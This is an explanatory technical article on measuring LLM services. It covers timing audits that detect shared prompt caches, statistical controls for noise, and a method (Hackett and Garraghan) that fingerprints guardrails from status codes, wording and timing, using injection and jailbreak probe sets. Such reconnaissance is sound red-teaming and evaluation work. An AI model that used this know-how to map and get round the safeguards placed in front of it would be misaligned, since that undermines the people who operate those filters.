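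Caching saves more time when the repeated opening of a prompt is longer. OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt Caching 201* reports a test of 2,300 runs in which caching made the first token arrive 7% sooner for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 67% sooner for prompts of 150,000 or more. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured time savings of 6.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.9% for GPT-4o on long tasks with many steps. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) lists load, prompt length, model size and hardware as the factors that determine how much the times with and without a cache overlap, and in some settings the two became indistinguishable.

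In the invented example from the first section, the first token arrives after 0.65 s, including 0.4 s for queueing and prompt processing. Suppose the application puts the same long instructions before every question, and caching them cuts the 0.4 s to 0.1 s. The first token then arrives after 0.35 s. If the sender built the baseline from uncached requests, the cutoff for classifying a request as blocked is just under 0.65 s, so a refusal that the model wrote looks like an upstream block.

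### How Gu and colleagues tested for a cache

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues audited 17 companies that sell access to models. They wanted to know which services cached prompts and whether unrelated customers shared a cache, because a fast reply could then reveal that somebody else had sent the same text. The audit works as follows:

1. Send a random prompt of about 5,000 tokens that nobody can have sent before, and time the reply. This request should miss the cache.
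2. Send another random prompt, so that the service has a chance to store it. Then send a prompt with the same opening and time that reply. This request should hit the cache, if there is one.
3. Measure the time to first token, since caching doesn't speed up the rest of the reply.
4. Collect 250 timings of each kind.
5. Compare the two sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and report a cache only if the p-value is below 10⁻⁸.
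6. To find out who shares the cache, let a different account send the first prompt in step 2.

Both kinds of timed request contain random text of the same length. They differ only in what was sent earlier, so a reliable timing difference is probably due to caching. Comparing a suspect prompt with harmless ones gives weaker evidence, because the prompts also differ in content and often in length.

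The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of hits with the share of misses that had arrived by each possible waiting time. Its statistic, D, is the hits' largest lead. With 250 timings in each group, the p-value is approximately exp(−250 D²), so a p-value below 10⁻⁸ requires a D of at least about 0.27. The hits would have a lead of that size if 65% of them, but only 38% of the misses, had arrived within 0.4 s. At the usual 5% threshold, a lead of 11 percentage points would be enough. The strict threshold makes sense for an audit that runs many tests on noisy connections, since a 5% threshold would produce a false report in about one of every 20 tests where no cache exists.

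### What the audits found, and what has changed

Gu and colleagues found that unrelated customers shared a cache at seven of the 17 providers, including OpenAI. The timings also indicated that OpenAI's embedding model was a decoder-only Transformer, in which each token's values depend only on earlier tokens. OpenAI had not published this detail.

The audit missed a real cache at DeepSeek, where it found no difference in the timings. A negative result therefore means only that any difference was too small for the test to detect.

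Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, repeated the experiment in late 2025 on OpenAI and on two companies that host other developers' models, Groq and Fireworks. Fahey sent requests directly and through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, and alternated hits and misses so that changes in network or load would affect both. The prompts had 4,096 tokens, of which the first 3,891 matched. Besides timing replies, Fahey read a field in which some services report how many prompt tokens came from the cache. Four of the 18 tests show how the two kinds of evidence can disagree:

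| Route and accounts | Mean, expected miss | Mean, expected hit | p-value | Cached tokens reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks through OpenRouter, two accounts | 0.428 s | 0.386 s | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | No |
| Groq through OpenRouter, two accounts | 0.396 s | 0.365 s | 0.0017 | Yes |
| OpenAI directly, one account | 0.825 s | 0.784 s | 0.13 | Yes |
| Groq directly, two accounts | 0.432 s | 0.292 s | 0.0083 | No |

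Fireworks and OpenAI had nearly the same difference in means, about 0.04 s, but only the one at Fireworks was detectable. The largest difference, 0.14 s, came from a test in which Groq reported no cached tokens. A 5% threshold would have detected the shared cache at Groq through OpenRouter, but it would also have produced a probable false positive on the direct route. In another test, Groq's cache hits were slower on average than its misses (0.766 s against 0.460 s), even though the token counts confirmed that the cache worked.

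None of the three providers showed cache sharing between accounts when Fahey sent requests to them directly. Sharing did occur through OpenRouter, which sent different customers' requests under its own account, so the provider treated them all as one customer. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider credentials.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, used cached-token counts instead of timing. In their test, customer A sends a prompt, customer B sends the same prompt, A repeats it, and B sends an unrelated one. The cached-token counts for these requests were 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 through five open-source gateways that shared one OpenAI account among customers. The third request confirms that the cache works, and the fourth that the service doesn't report cached tokens for every prompt. Sun and colleagues also found sharing for 12 of 28 popular models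 on OpenRouter. They counted a trial as inconclusive if the gateway had retried a request or changed its route.

The providers' published rules have changed since the first audit. OpenAI now says that organizations don't share caches. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the same rule and adds that workspaces within an organization don't share caches either, at least on Anthropic's own API. Microsoft's *prompt caching* rules out sharing between Azure subscriptions, although the first audit had found global sharing on Azure. Mistral's *Prompt caching* describes a cache, although that audit had detected none at Mistral. Someone who contacts one of these services directly should therefore expect cache hits mainly from their own organization's earlier requests.

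The original test can also miss a modern cache. On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI by default caches the opening of a prompt only up to the end of a message. If two long messages share their first 95% and then differ, the second can't reuse what was cached for the first, so an audit like Fahey's would find no cache unless the sender marked the end of the shared part.

### Keeping the cache out of a baseline

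A sender can force a cache miss by starting every prompt, harmless or suspect, with a new random string. The string has to come first because a later change leaves more of the cache usable. In *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), two prompts shared a passage of 2,119 tokens. A change at token 1,990 left about 124 of 125 stored segments usable, while a change at token 5 left none. The paper warns that requests meant to miss the cache sometimes hit it unnoticed, which makes cached and uncached requests look equally fast.

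In a chat application, the developer's instructions come before anything the user types, so a random string from the user can't prevent a cache hit. The sender can instead send a throwaway request first, so that all the timed requests are likely to hit the cache. The timed requests have to follow soon, because Anthropic by default keeps an entry for five minutes from the start of the last request that used it. They also can't come too quickly, because OpenAI stores entries on individual machines and may send traffic above 15 requests per minute to other machines, where the cache is empty.

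Developers can check whether a request used the cache in OpenAI's `cached_tokens` field or Anthropic's `cache_read_input_tokens` field. As with other token counts, a number above zero is also some evidence that the request reached the model service. But OpenAI's field counts tokens billed at the cached price, and OpenAI doesn't promise that every request with cached tokens is faster.

### Noise from the network, the queue and the route

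The same controls help against other sources of noise, which affect different parts of the total time. Streaming helps separate these sources because queueing mainly affects the time to first token, as *Mirage* (2026) notes.

**Connection set-up.** A new connection requires an address lookup and an exchange of messages before the client can send the request. *What We Measure*, from the speed-test site MyAISpeed, includes these steps in its time to the first byte. Opening the connection and agreeing on encryption typically add two round trips, or 0.16 s with the invented round trip of 0.08 s, so a block that takes 0.23 s on an open connection takes 0.39 s on a new one. Reusing one connection for all requests and discarding the first timing removes this delay from the measurements.

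Network delay varies from moment to moment, which is called jitter. Taking the median over repeated requests reduces the influence of the slow ones. The sender can check whether the network is causing a delay by separately timing the opening of a connection, which doesn't involve the model. Operators can avoid network noise by reading the time to first token from the model server's counters, as in *Governing the KV Cache*.

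**Server load.** For *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) collected over 900,000 times to first token for Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock. They sent prompts of fewer than 10 tokens from seven regions to six, 40 times every 15 minutes, for three days in August 2025 and again in January 2026. In London, median times rose during the local day. For requests from London, Northern Virginia and Oregon, the 95th percentile was higher in the home region than in a region on another continent. Connection times stayed steady, which suggests that queues at the service caused the delays.

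Alternating harmless and suspect requests, as Fahey did with cache hits and misses, therefore works better than comparing suspect requests with a baseline from another time of day. Customers can sometimes pay for steadier service. In tests by Bian and colleagues, OpenAI's priority tier cut GPT-4o's average response time from 9.39 to 5.08 s, and its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) from 26% to 16%.

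Overload can be hard to recognize from the spread of the timings alone. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) tested vLLM, a program for running language models, with 8,192-token prompts and default settings. The median time to first token was 63.3 s, and the 95th percentile was only 2.2 times as long. The queue was delaying almost every request, but a sender who looked only at this ratio and not at the median might think the service was lightly loaded.

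**Batching.** Servers process several requests together to use their hardware efficiently, so other customers' requests affect both the wait for the first token and the pace of later ones. Alternating the requests helps here too, though it can't put a pair of them in the same batch.

Bian and colleagues sent the same question to Llama-3.1-70B from three American states. The coefficient of variation was 135% in Wisconsin, 106% in Utah and 43% in South Carolina. The sender should therefore test from one location as well as use one service region. If a gateway can choose among providers, the sender should also name one, as Fahey did.

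A gateway may also switch models without telling the customer. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) explains that this can produce two or more clusters of response times. A sender might mistake the faster responses of a smaller model for blocks. The paper's method repeats each request within a short period to limit outside influences, but still uses timing only as supporting evidence. Two clusters among the harmless requests suggest that the route isn't stable.

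Harmless prompts should have the same number of tokens as the suspect one. Fahey built prompts from single letters separated by spaces, because most models count each letter with its space as one token. This gives exact lengths, but if a guardrail's checking time depends on the content, random letters are a poor substitute for ordinary questions.

### Noise from generation and from the client

Reasoning models write hidden text before the visible answer. At 0.02 s per token, 200 hidden tokens delay the answer by 4 s. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard*, a comparison of model services, measures the time to first token, which ends at the first reasoning token if the service shares its reasoning, while the time to first answer token in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* includes the reasoning. A sender should use one definition throughout, keep the reasoning setting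 fixed and check the number of reasoning tokens if the reply includes it. Even at a fixed setting, the model may reason for longer about a suspect prompt than about a harmless one of the same length.

The pace of visible text can also vary. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. This speeds up generation more when the guesses are right. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore calls for varied prompts, since output speed depends on the type of text. A stock refusal is easy to guess, so a model may write one faster than its usual pace. A low time per token is therefore weak evidence of a canned message.

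When a filter or gateway buffers the reply, the gaps between chunks reflect the buffer's timing rather than how fast the model generates text. Recording when each chunk arrives can reveal this buffering. If the whole reply arrives at once, the sender can compare the total times of replies of similar length instead.

Client software can add the largest delays. Many libraries automatically repeat a request after an overload or a server error, and report only the final result. Some LiteLLM guardrails return a 500 for a block, which a library may treat as a temporary fault and retry. Suppose it sends the prompt three times, gets a block after 0.23 s each time, and pauses for 0.5 s and then 1 s between attempts. The application receives one failure after 2.19 s, almost twice the 1.13 s of a model refusal in the example. Turning off automatic retries, or logging each attempt separately, solves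 the problem.

### How many requests a comparison needs

Controls reduce noise, and repetition averages out some of the rest. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number of requests needed in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. To detect a difference of 0.2 s when the standard deviation is 0.5 s, the sender needs 15.68 × 2.5² = 98 requests per group. The number falls with the square of the difference:

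| Difference to detect | Requests per group (standard deviation 0.5 s) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 392 |
| 0.2 s | 98 |
| 0.42 s (one-word answer against an upstream block in the example) | 23 |
| 1 s | 4 |
| 3 s | Fewer than 1 |

The last two rows are too optimistic because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. A sender has to estimate it from the same few timings, which raises the 4 to about 6. When the difference is several seconds, a few harmless requests still show how much the times vary, and one or two suspect requests will then stand out.

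Response times on real services can vary much more than in this example. Bian and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o on the default tier imply a standard deviation of 2.45 s, so detecting a 0.2 s difference would take about 2,350 requests per group. On the priority tier, the standard deviation is 0.81 s, and about 250 requests per group would be enough. These figures come from answers of up to 512 tokens over three days. Response times would vary less for short answers to requests sent close together.

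Alternating suspect and harmless requests can also reduce the number needed. If the sender compares each suspect request with the harmless one sent just before it, any delay that affects both cancels out. The sender then needs n × (1 − r) pairs, where r is the correlation between the two times in a pair. With a correlation of 0.8, the 98 requests per group become about 20 pairs.

The formula relies on group averages being roughly normally distributed, and a few very long delays can break that assumption. Suppose 99 replies in 100 take exactly 0.65 s and one takes 60 s. That one reply raises the standard deviation to 5.9 s but leaves the median at 0.65 s. The formula then gives about 13,700 requests per group to detect a difference of 0.2 s. A standard deviation larger than the mean, as for Llama-3.1-70B in Wisconsin, is a sign of very long delays, since response times can't be negative.

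When delays are long-tailed, it is better to compare medians or use a test that depends only on the order of the timings, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. A 60 s reply affects that test no more than a 6 s reply would, if all the other replies are faster. The sample-size formula doesn't apply directly to these tests, but a sender can estimate the sample size by simulation. The sender draws two random groups from recorded harmless timings, subtracts 0.2 s from one group, runs the test, and increases the group size until the test detects the difference in 80% of the draws.

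## Detecting a guardrail from status codes, wording and timing together

A small timing difference can take hundreds of requests to detect, but a guardrail's block often also changes the reply's status code or wording, which can show up within a handful of requests. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan combined all three kinds of evidence to test whether a system had a guardrail, and then whether the guardrail or the model had produced a particular refusal. They used only what the system's API returned.

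### Forty prompts per system

According to Mindgard's summary of Hackett and Garraghan's study, the method has four steps:

1. Send ten harmless prompts on different subjects and in different styles. The replies form the baseline.
2. Send three sets of ten prompts that a guardrail might stop, one each for prompt injection, toxic content and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its training to refuse).
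3. Compare the replies with the baseline, one feature at a time.
4. Record the features that changed as the guardrail's "fingerprint", and use it to label later refusals.

For step 2, the researchers chose prompts that should trigger a guardrail without causing the model itself to refuse. If the model also refused these prompts, the replies would differ from the baseline whether or not a guardrail was present.

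| Signal | Features compared | Possible effect of a block |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP | Status code, headers, structure of the body | A non-200 status or an added content-filter header |
| Wording | Explicit blocking language, repeated replies | The same canned message for different prompts |
| Timing | Total response time, estimated time per generated token | A faster reply |

Repeated wording can help reveal a guardrail even when the sender doesn't know the block message in advance. According to Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests*, the company's gateway stops a blocked prompt before it reaches the model and returns a message that the operator has configured. If ten different prompts return exactly the same sentence, it is probably a canned message.

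The researchers tried the method on all 162 combinations of nine guardrails, six blocking patterns and three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). A blocking pattern is how a block appears to the sender, such as an error status, a special header or a normal 200 response with a generic apology. The researchers also tested the models without a guardrail for comparison.

### Fisher's test for status codes

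For yes-or-no features, such as whether a reply has a non-200 status, Hackett and Garraghan used Fisher's exact test, which works even with very few replies.

Suppose all ten harmless prompts return a 200, and six of ten suspect prompts return something else. If the type of prompt made no difference, the six non-200 replies could have fallen anywhere among the 20 requests. The chance that all six fall on suspect prompts is

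(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) × (7/17) × (6/16) × (5/15) ≈ 0.0054

All six falling on harmless prompts would be equally unlikely, so the two-sided p-value is twice as large, about 0.011. If all ten suspect prompts and none of the harmless ones return a non-200 status, p is about 0.00001, because only two of the 184,756 ways to place ten non-200 replies among 20 requests separate the groups completely.

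One random error in the baseline weakens the result. With eight non-200 replies among the suspect prompts and none among the harmless ones, p is 0.0007. If one harmless request also fails, perhaps because a server was overloaded, p rises to 0.0055.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with ten timings

Response times can take any value, so the researchers compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, as in the cache audits. Each set has only ten suspect timings and the baseline has only ten, so the gap between their distributions has to be far larger than in those audits to be statistically significant.

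The table compares the two tests for a guardrail that blocks some of the ten suspect prompts and no harmless ones. It assumes that every block changes the status code and arrives before all the harmless replies, and that the remaining suspect replies don't increase the lead.

| Suspect prompts blocked | p from status codes (Fisher) | p from response times (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.087 | 0.42 |
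| 5 of 10 | 0.033 | 0.17 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.011 | 0.052 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.0031 | 0.012 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.0007 | 0.0021 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

The timing test needs seven blocks to reach the usual 5% threshold, while the status-code test needs only five. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test used for timing looks for the largest lead one group of replies has over the other at any waiting time, and a large lead is more likely to occur by chance somewhere in that range than at a single waiting time. A sender who chose a cutoff in advance, such as the blocking boundary used at web firewalls, could instead count the replies that arrived before it and apply Fisher's test to the counts.

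Ten prompts are therefore enough only if the guardrail blocks most of them. The guardrail that Zhang and colleagues tested stopped fewer than a third of the attack prompts. It would typically block three in a set of ten, and Fisher's test would give p = 0.21. With 40 prompts in each group and 12 blocks, p would fall to about 0.0002. Hackett and Garraghan avoided this problem by choosing prompts that guardrails were likely to catch, but a guardrail with an unusual purpose, such as keeping a company's project names out of prompts, might let all 30 of those prompts through.

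Either test can show that two groups differ, but not that a guardrail caused the difference, so the researchers also considered the direction of each change. More non-200 replies or shorter response times suggest a block. Longer response times don't fit an upstream block, but an output filter that checks the finished answer might cause them.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Testing many features on three sets of prompts will produce some low p-values by chance. Hackett and Garraghan report q < 0.001 for the difference between harmless and malicious prompts. A q-value is usually a p-value adjusted for the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among results accepted as significant.

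The most common adjustment is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Suppose a system always returns a 200, and its guardrail blocks nine of the ten prompt-injection attempts but nothing in the other two sets. Four features and three sets make 12 tests, and the nine other than those for the header, the repeated text and the response time in the injection set show no difference. These are the results for that set (invented):

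| Feature | Harmless prompts | Injection prompts | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-200 status | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra header | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.00012 | 0.0007 |
| Same text as another reply | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.00012 | 0.0007 |
| Total time | All over 5.9 s | 9 under 0.3 s | 0.00022 | 0.0009 |

To calculate q, one ranks the 12 p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by 12 and divides it by its rank. The third-smallest gives 0.00022 × 12/3 = 0.0009, and the second-smallest gives 0.00012 × 12/2 = 0.0007. The smallest would give 0.0014, but its q cannot exceed that of the next-larger p-value, so it is also 0.0007.

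If only the header had changed, its q would have stayed at 0.0014. A signal therefore looks stronger after the correction when others change with it, but the three changes here aren't independent evidence, because the same nine blocks caused them all.

The example also shows why it helps to keep the three sets separate. If the sender combined them, the header would appear in nine of 30 suspect replies and none of ten harmless ones, and p would rise from 0.00012 to 0.08. The sender would probably miss the injection guardrail.

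Separate sets also reveal which kinds of content a guardrail detects. In Hackett and Garraghan's tests, these categories broadly matched the vendors' descriptions. One classifier that its vendor described as a prompt injection detector also showed a weak signal for jailbreaks, which is plausible because the two kinds of attack often use similar text.

### Detection rates for three methods

The full method found the guardrail in all 162 configurations. The researchers compared it with two simpler approaches, one that used only HTTP signals and one that used a language model to judge from the reply bodies whether a guardrail was present.

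| Method | Guardrails detected | False alarms without a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP signals only | 67% | Not given in Mindgard's summary |
| Language model as judge | 86% | 33% |
| HTTP, wording and timing | 100% | None |

The HTTP method failed when a blocking pattern didn't visibly change the HTTP response. Each of the six patterns accounts for 27 of the 162 configurations. If four patterns changed the response and two didn't, the method would detect 108 configurations, or 66.7%. Its 67% detection rate therefore probably reflects the researchers' choice of patterns. A sender who looked only at HTTP signals would do much worse if most real services returned a plain 200 with an apology.

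The judge, by contrast, could recognize a block in a 200 reply, but it also mistook some ordinary refusals for blocks. If half of all systems had guardrails, only 72% of its positive verdicts would be right. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the judge saw only the response bodies. It might have made fewer mistakes if it had also received the status codes, headers and baseline replies.

### Using the fingerprint on new refusals

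Even when a guardrail has been detected, a particular refusal may have come from the model, so the method compares the new reply with the recorded fingerprint. In the invented example above, a reply with the extra header and the repeated sentence would count as a block, and a refusal with different wording and no extra header would count as the model's.

The researchers recovered all six expected fingerprints and tested them on 100 new prompts. The average F1 score for separating blocks from model refusals was 98%, and five of the nine guardrails scored 100%. If the 98% is an average over the nine guardrails, the other four averaged about 95 or 96%.

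What an F1 score of 98% means for an individual refusal depends on the mix of replies. The score is

F1 = 2 × correct blocks ÷ (2 × correct blocks + false blocks + missed blocks)

Mindgard's summary doesn't give the mix of blocks and model refusals among the 100 prompts, so readers can't tell from the 98% F1 score alone how well the method recognizes a refusal. If there were 50 of each, and the method missed one block and labelled one refusal as a block, F1 would be 98 ÷ 100 = 0.98, and the method would have labelled 49 of the 50 refusals correctly. If there were 90 blocks and ten refusals, and the method found every block but labelled four refusals as blocks, F1 would be 180 ÷ 184, which is also about 0.98, although 40% of the refusals would have the wrong label. With that mix, labelling every reply as a block would still give 0.95.

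A fingerprint also applies only to the system it came from, so the method has to probe each target before it can label that target's refusals, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The 100 prompts were new, but the fingerprints came from the same systems being tested. An update can make a fingerprint obsolete, as when LiteLLM changed the status code for one guardrail's blocks from 500 to 400. Mindgard recommends repeating the tests whenever the model, the guardrail or the application changes.

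A fingerprint also does not show when the guardrail acted. Mindgard suggests that the method can recognize "an input that never reached the model", but that follows only if the guardrail finishes checking the prompt before the model receives it. The label "block" covers both upstream and output blocks, and separating them requires evidence about the filter's position, such as the rejection times from DALL·E 3.

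Most of the method doesn't work on saved transcripts alone. Zhang and colleagues note that evaluations usually score stored text, which has no status codes, headers or timings. Repeated wording might still be visible in a transcript, but it is weaker evidence without the HTTP signals.

The fingerprint describes how a block looks. AP-Test, introduced in *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), instead checks whether a particular guardrail is present by comparing the system's refusal rate with that guardrail's own. It identified four open-source guardrails perfectly in several sets of tests, but Yang and colleagues left rule-based filters and closed-source guardrails to future work.

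### Short refusals as false alarms

Hackett and Garraghan found HTTP and wording signals the most reliable, and treated timing as supporting evidence. A model without a guardrail sometimes gave shorter answers to malicious prompts, and these faster replies looked like blocked requests.

In the invented example from the first section, a full answer takes 6.63 s and a model refusal takes 1.13 s. If the model refuses all ten suspect prompts, every refusal arrives before every harmless answer, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives p = 0.00001. Ten upstream blocks at 0.23 s would give the same value. The groups do differ, but when the model refuses, the difference comes from the length of the replies.

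More data would not fix this, because the sender has misinterpreted a real difference rather than missed one in the noise. With 100 prompts in each group, the p-value would be tiny, but the conclusion would still be wrong.

HTTP signals are less vulnerable because a model normally controls only the text of its reply, so its refusal can't change a 200 to a 403 or add a header. Other components can do so for reasons unrelated to content, such as a quota, but these would usually affect harmless prompts too. Wording is somewhat more vulnerable because a model may give the same stock refusal to several prompts.

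Time per generated token can help separate refusals from blocks. Hackett and Garraghan used an estimate of it, though Mindgard's summary doesn't give the formula. In the invented example, the refusal and the block both take less total time than a full answer, but total time divided by tokens is higher than a full answer's for the refusal and lower for the block. A very short canned message, such as "Request blocked.", would remove this contrast because its time per token would rise too.

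Adding short answers to the baseline helps more. If three of the ten harmless prompts called for a one-word answer, which takes 0.65 s, those answers would arrive before the refusals, and the refusals' largest lead would fall from 100 to 70 percentage points. The p-value would rise to 0.012. If this were the smallest of 12 p-values, the correction would multiply it by 12, to 0.15, which is above the 5% threshold, so the false alarm would disappear. Ten upstream blocks at 0.23 s would still arrive before every harmless reply, so their p-value would remain 0.00001.

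How often refusals cause false alarms depends on the model. *VerbosityGuard*, which proposes detecting successful jailbreaks by the length of replies, reports 1,751 results from 51 models. Refusals averaged 857 tokens and compliant answers 1,356. At 0.02 s per token, the average compliant answer would take about 10 s longer than the average refusal. But the lengths overlapped a great deal. The AUC was only 0.651, so a randomly chosen compliant answer was longer than a randomly chosen refusal about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if length carried no information.

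For individual models, the AUC ranged from 0.456 to 0.887. At the lower end, refusals tended to be slightly longer than answers, so timing would not give this kind of false alarm. At the upper end, ten prompts per group would often be enough to cause a false alarm. Across all models, the average difference was 0.369 standard deviations. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, detecting it would take about 115 replies per group. These figures are only a rough guide to Hackett and Garraghan's situation, because *VerbosityGuard* compares refusals with answers to jailbreak prompts, and answers to harmless prompts may have different lengths.

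### How much 162 configurations prove

The 162 configurations aren't independent, because they reuse the same nine guardrails, six patterns and three models. If they were independent and randomly chosen, detecting all of them would put the true detection rate above 98% with 95% confidence. An input guardrail decides before the model writes anything, so its decision doesn't depend on which model is behind it. Zhang and colleagues saw this in their tests when one guardrail blocked 81 of 100 prompts in front of one model and 81 of the same 100 in front of another. Adding a third model, or another way of reporting the block, would add little information about whether that guardrail catches the prompts.

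The lower limit is 72% if only the nine guardrails are counted as independent, and 61% if only the six patterns are. The right limit is somewhere between 61% and 98%. None of these three limits applies to guardrails in general, because the researchers did not pick the nine at random.

The controls are an even smaller sample. Without a guardrail there is no blocking pattern, so only the model can vary. Mindgard's summary doesn't give the number of controls, but one for each model would make three, and the judge's 33% false-alarm rate would then be one mistake in three. The researchers may also have run each control several times. With three controls, a method that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 63%, again with 95% confidence. With 30 independent controls, the limit would be just under 10%.

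The controls matter because a program that always reported a guardrail would also have found all 162. False alarms are most likely with models that refuse in a few stock words, and three models can't represent the whole range.

Mindgard's summary doesn't mention any tests on services already in use. Every guardrail appeared with every blocking pattern and every model, which suggests that the researchers built the configurations themselves. Real services may have several guardrails, a cache or automatic retries, and their replies may change with load or between versions. The 100% result shows that the signals are strong enough to detect one known guardrail that behaves consistently, but it doesn't give the detection rate for a service where several components can stop a request.

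Mindgard has a commercial interest in the method. Its summary recommends such reconnaissance for AI red teaming, the simulated attacks that security companies run for clients. The basic finding is still plausible, since a changed status code or a canned sentence is easy to detect, but the exact rates need independent confirmation. Zhang and colleagues cite the 98% figure but did not measure it again.

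Operators could run this check on their own systems. Redpanda's gateway, for instance, records a guardrail's action in the trace of each request. An operator with such records could have one team label each refusal as a guardrail block or a model refusal, using only the API replies, and then compare the labels with the traces. If the replies included a few hundred model refusals, the comparison would show how often the method mistakes one for a block.

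## Benchmarks whose prompts never reached the model

A benchmark sends hundreds or thousands of prompts to a model and reduces the replies to a score. If a filter stops some of the prompts, the evaluator must decide how to score the missing answers. Counting them as wrong is simplest, but then the score depends on the filter as well as the model. In several studies from 2026, the scoring choice could change a model's rank.

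### How blocks lower a capability score

In *GlobeBench*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to predict how a software environment, such as a database or a text game, would respond to an action. Four Claude models returned no answer to a total of 3,696 prompts because of what the study calls provider refusals. The researchers attribute nearly all of these refusals to Anthropic's safeguards against cyber harm, which can also stop harmless security work. They scored each unanswered prompt as a failure.

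If a provider blocks *b* of *N* prompts, a score calculated this way can't exceed (*N* − *b*)/*N*. The table lists each model's published score, this ceiling, and the score the model would get if the blocked prompts were left out.

| Model | Blocked, of 1,632 | Published score | Ceiling | Score without blocked prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 675 | 26.35% | 58.6% | 44.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 668 | 21.63% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
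| Claude Opus 5 | 1,044 | 15.93% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,309 | 7.29% | 19.8% | 36.8% |

Claude Fable 5 came 18th of the 20 models. Even with a perfect score on the prompts that reached it, it would have ranked below Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that scored 20.04% and isn't one of the four with provider refusals. The two versions of Opus 5 have very different published scores but did almost equally well on the prompts they answered.

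The filter didn't choose prompts at random, so the last column may be biased. Across all models, the success rate was 43.49% when the action changed nothing in the environment and 5.10% when it affected things the action didn't name. If the filter stopped mostly hard prompts, leaving them out makes a model look better than it is.

Opus 5.5 got 430 prompts right, so without the filter it would have scored between 26.35% (every blocked prompt wrong) and 67.7% (every blocked prompt right). GPT-6 Astra led the benchmark with 49.57%. To match it, Opus 5.5 would have needed to get 379 of its 675 blocked prompts right, or 56%, compared with the 45% it got right among the 957 prompts that Anthropic let through. A fairer comparison would score both models on those 957 prompts, which anyone can do because Saban and colleagues released the results for each prompt.

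Only 526 of the prompts were about code, so at least 783 of the blocks on Fable 5 affected prompts about business software, games, mathematics and science, or dialogue.

### How blocks improve a safety score

A missing answer usually improves a model's score on a safety benchmark, because the benchmark counts harmful answers. For BioDisclose, the set of 480 risky biomedical prompts, Zhu and colleagues classify the result of each request as a normal answer, a refusal written by the model, or a block by the provider. They still read the refusals, because a model may decline in its first sentence and then give technical details anyway. A block contains no text to read, so they assign it the lowest disclosure level.

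GPT-5.6-Sol gave detailed or more serious answers to 103 of the 480 requests, or 21.5%. Excluding the 93 blocked requests raises the rate to 26.6%. Zhu and colleagues report both rates and treat the first as the main result because they set out to test the whole service that customers use.

The 26.6% isn't an estimate of how the model would behave without the filter, because nobody knows how it would have answered the blocked requests, which may well have been the most dangerous ones. If it had disclosed details in response to all of them, the rate over all 480 requests would have been 40.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 36.7%, so OpenAI's service disclosed less than Google's, but it's unclear from these data which model would disclose less by itself.

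Some studies count provider blocks and model refusals together. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests AI agents on security exercises, counts a run as refused if the model's message matches a list of apologetic phrases or if the provider returns `content_filter`. For one of its two benchmarks, the paper counts refused runs as failures in the main score and reports the refusal rate beside it. Readers can't tell from that rate how many of the refusals came from the model.

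### Filters that block a prompt only sometimes

*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested six models on a guessing game. One copy of the model sees a set of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and asks yes/no questions to identify a secretly chosen one. Another copy sees only the chosen paragraph and answers. Every prompt to the first copy includes the whole set, which at its largest is 1,024 paragraphs, or about 126,000 tokens.

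Two providers rejected some of these prompts with an HTTP 400. Z.ai rejected every prompt with 1,024 paragraphs, and Moonshot rejected prompts with 512 and 1,024. The errors referred only to the prompt as a whole. Three paragraphs caused the rejections: one about frigates in Taiwan's navy, one about a Chinese intellectual purged by the government, and one about an activist from Hong Kong. Potash replaced these paragraphs for the affected models and played the games with the new sets.

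Without this replacement, the blocks would have looked like a weakness with long prompts, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain something that a filter rejects. If three of 1,024 paragraphs trigger the filter, a random selection of 64 contains at least one of them about 18% of the time, and a selection of 512 does about 88% of the time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 won the most games, 56 of 68. If Potash had scored all of Kimi K3's games with 512 or 1,024 paragraphs as losses, the model would have had 47 wins and come fourth.

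Moonshot's filter was also inconsistent. It blocked one prompt ten times out of ten, although the same prompt had passed twice before. It let only one of the eight games with 1,024 paragraphs run to the end. Potash therefore counted a prompt as blocked after one block, but as passed only after three passes in a row.

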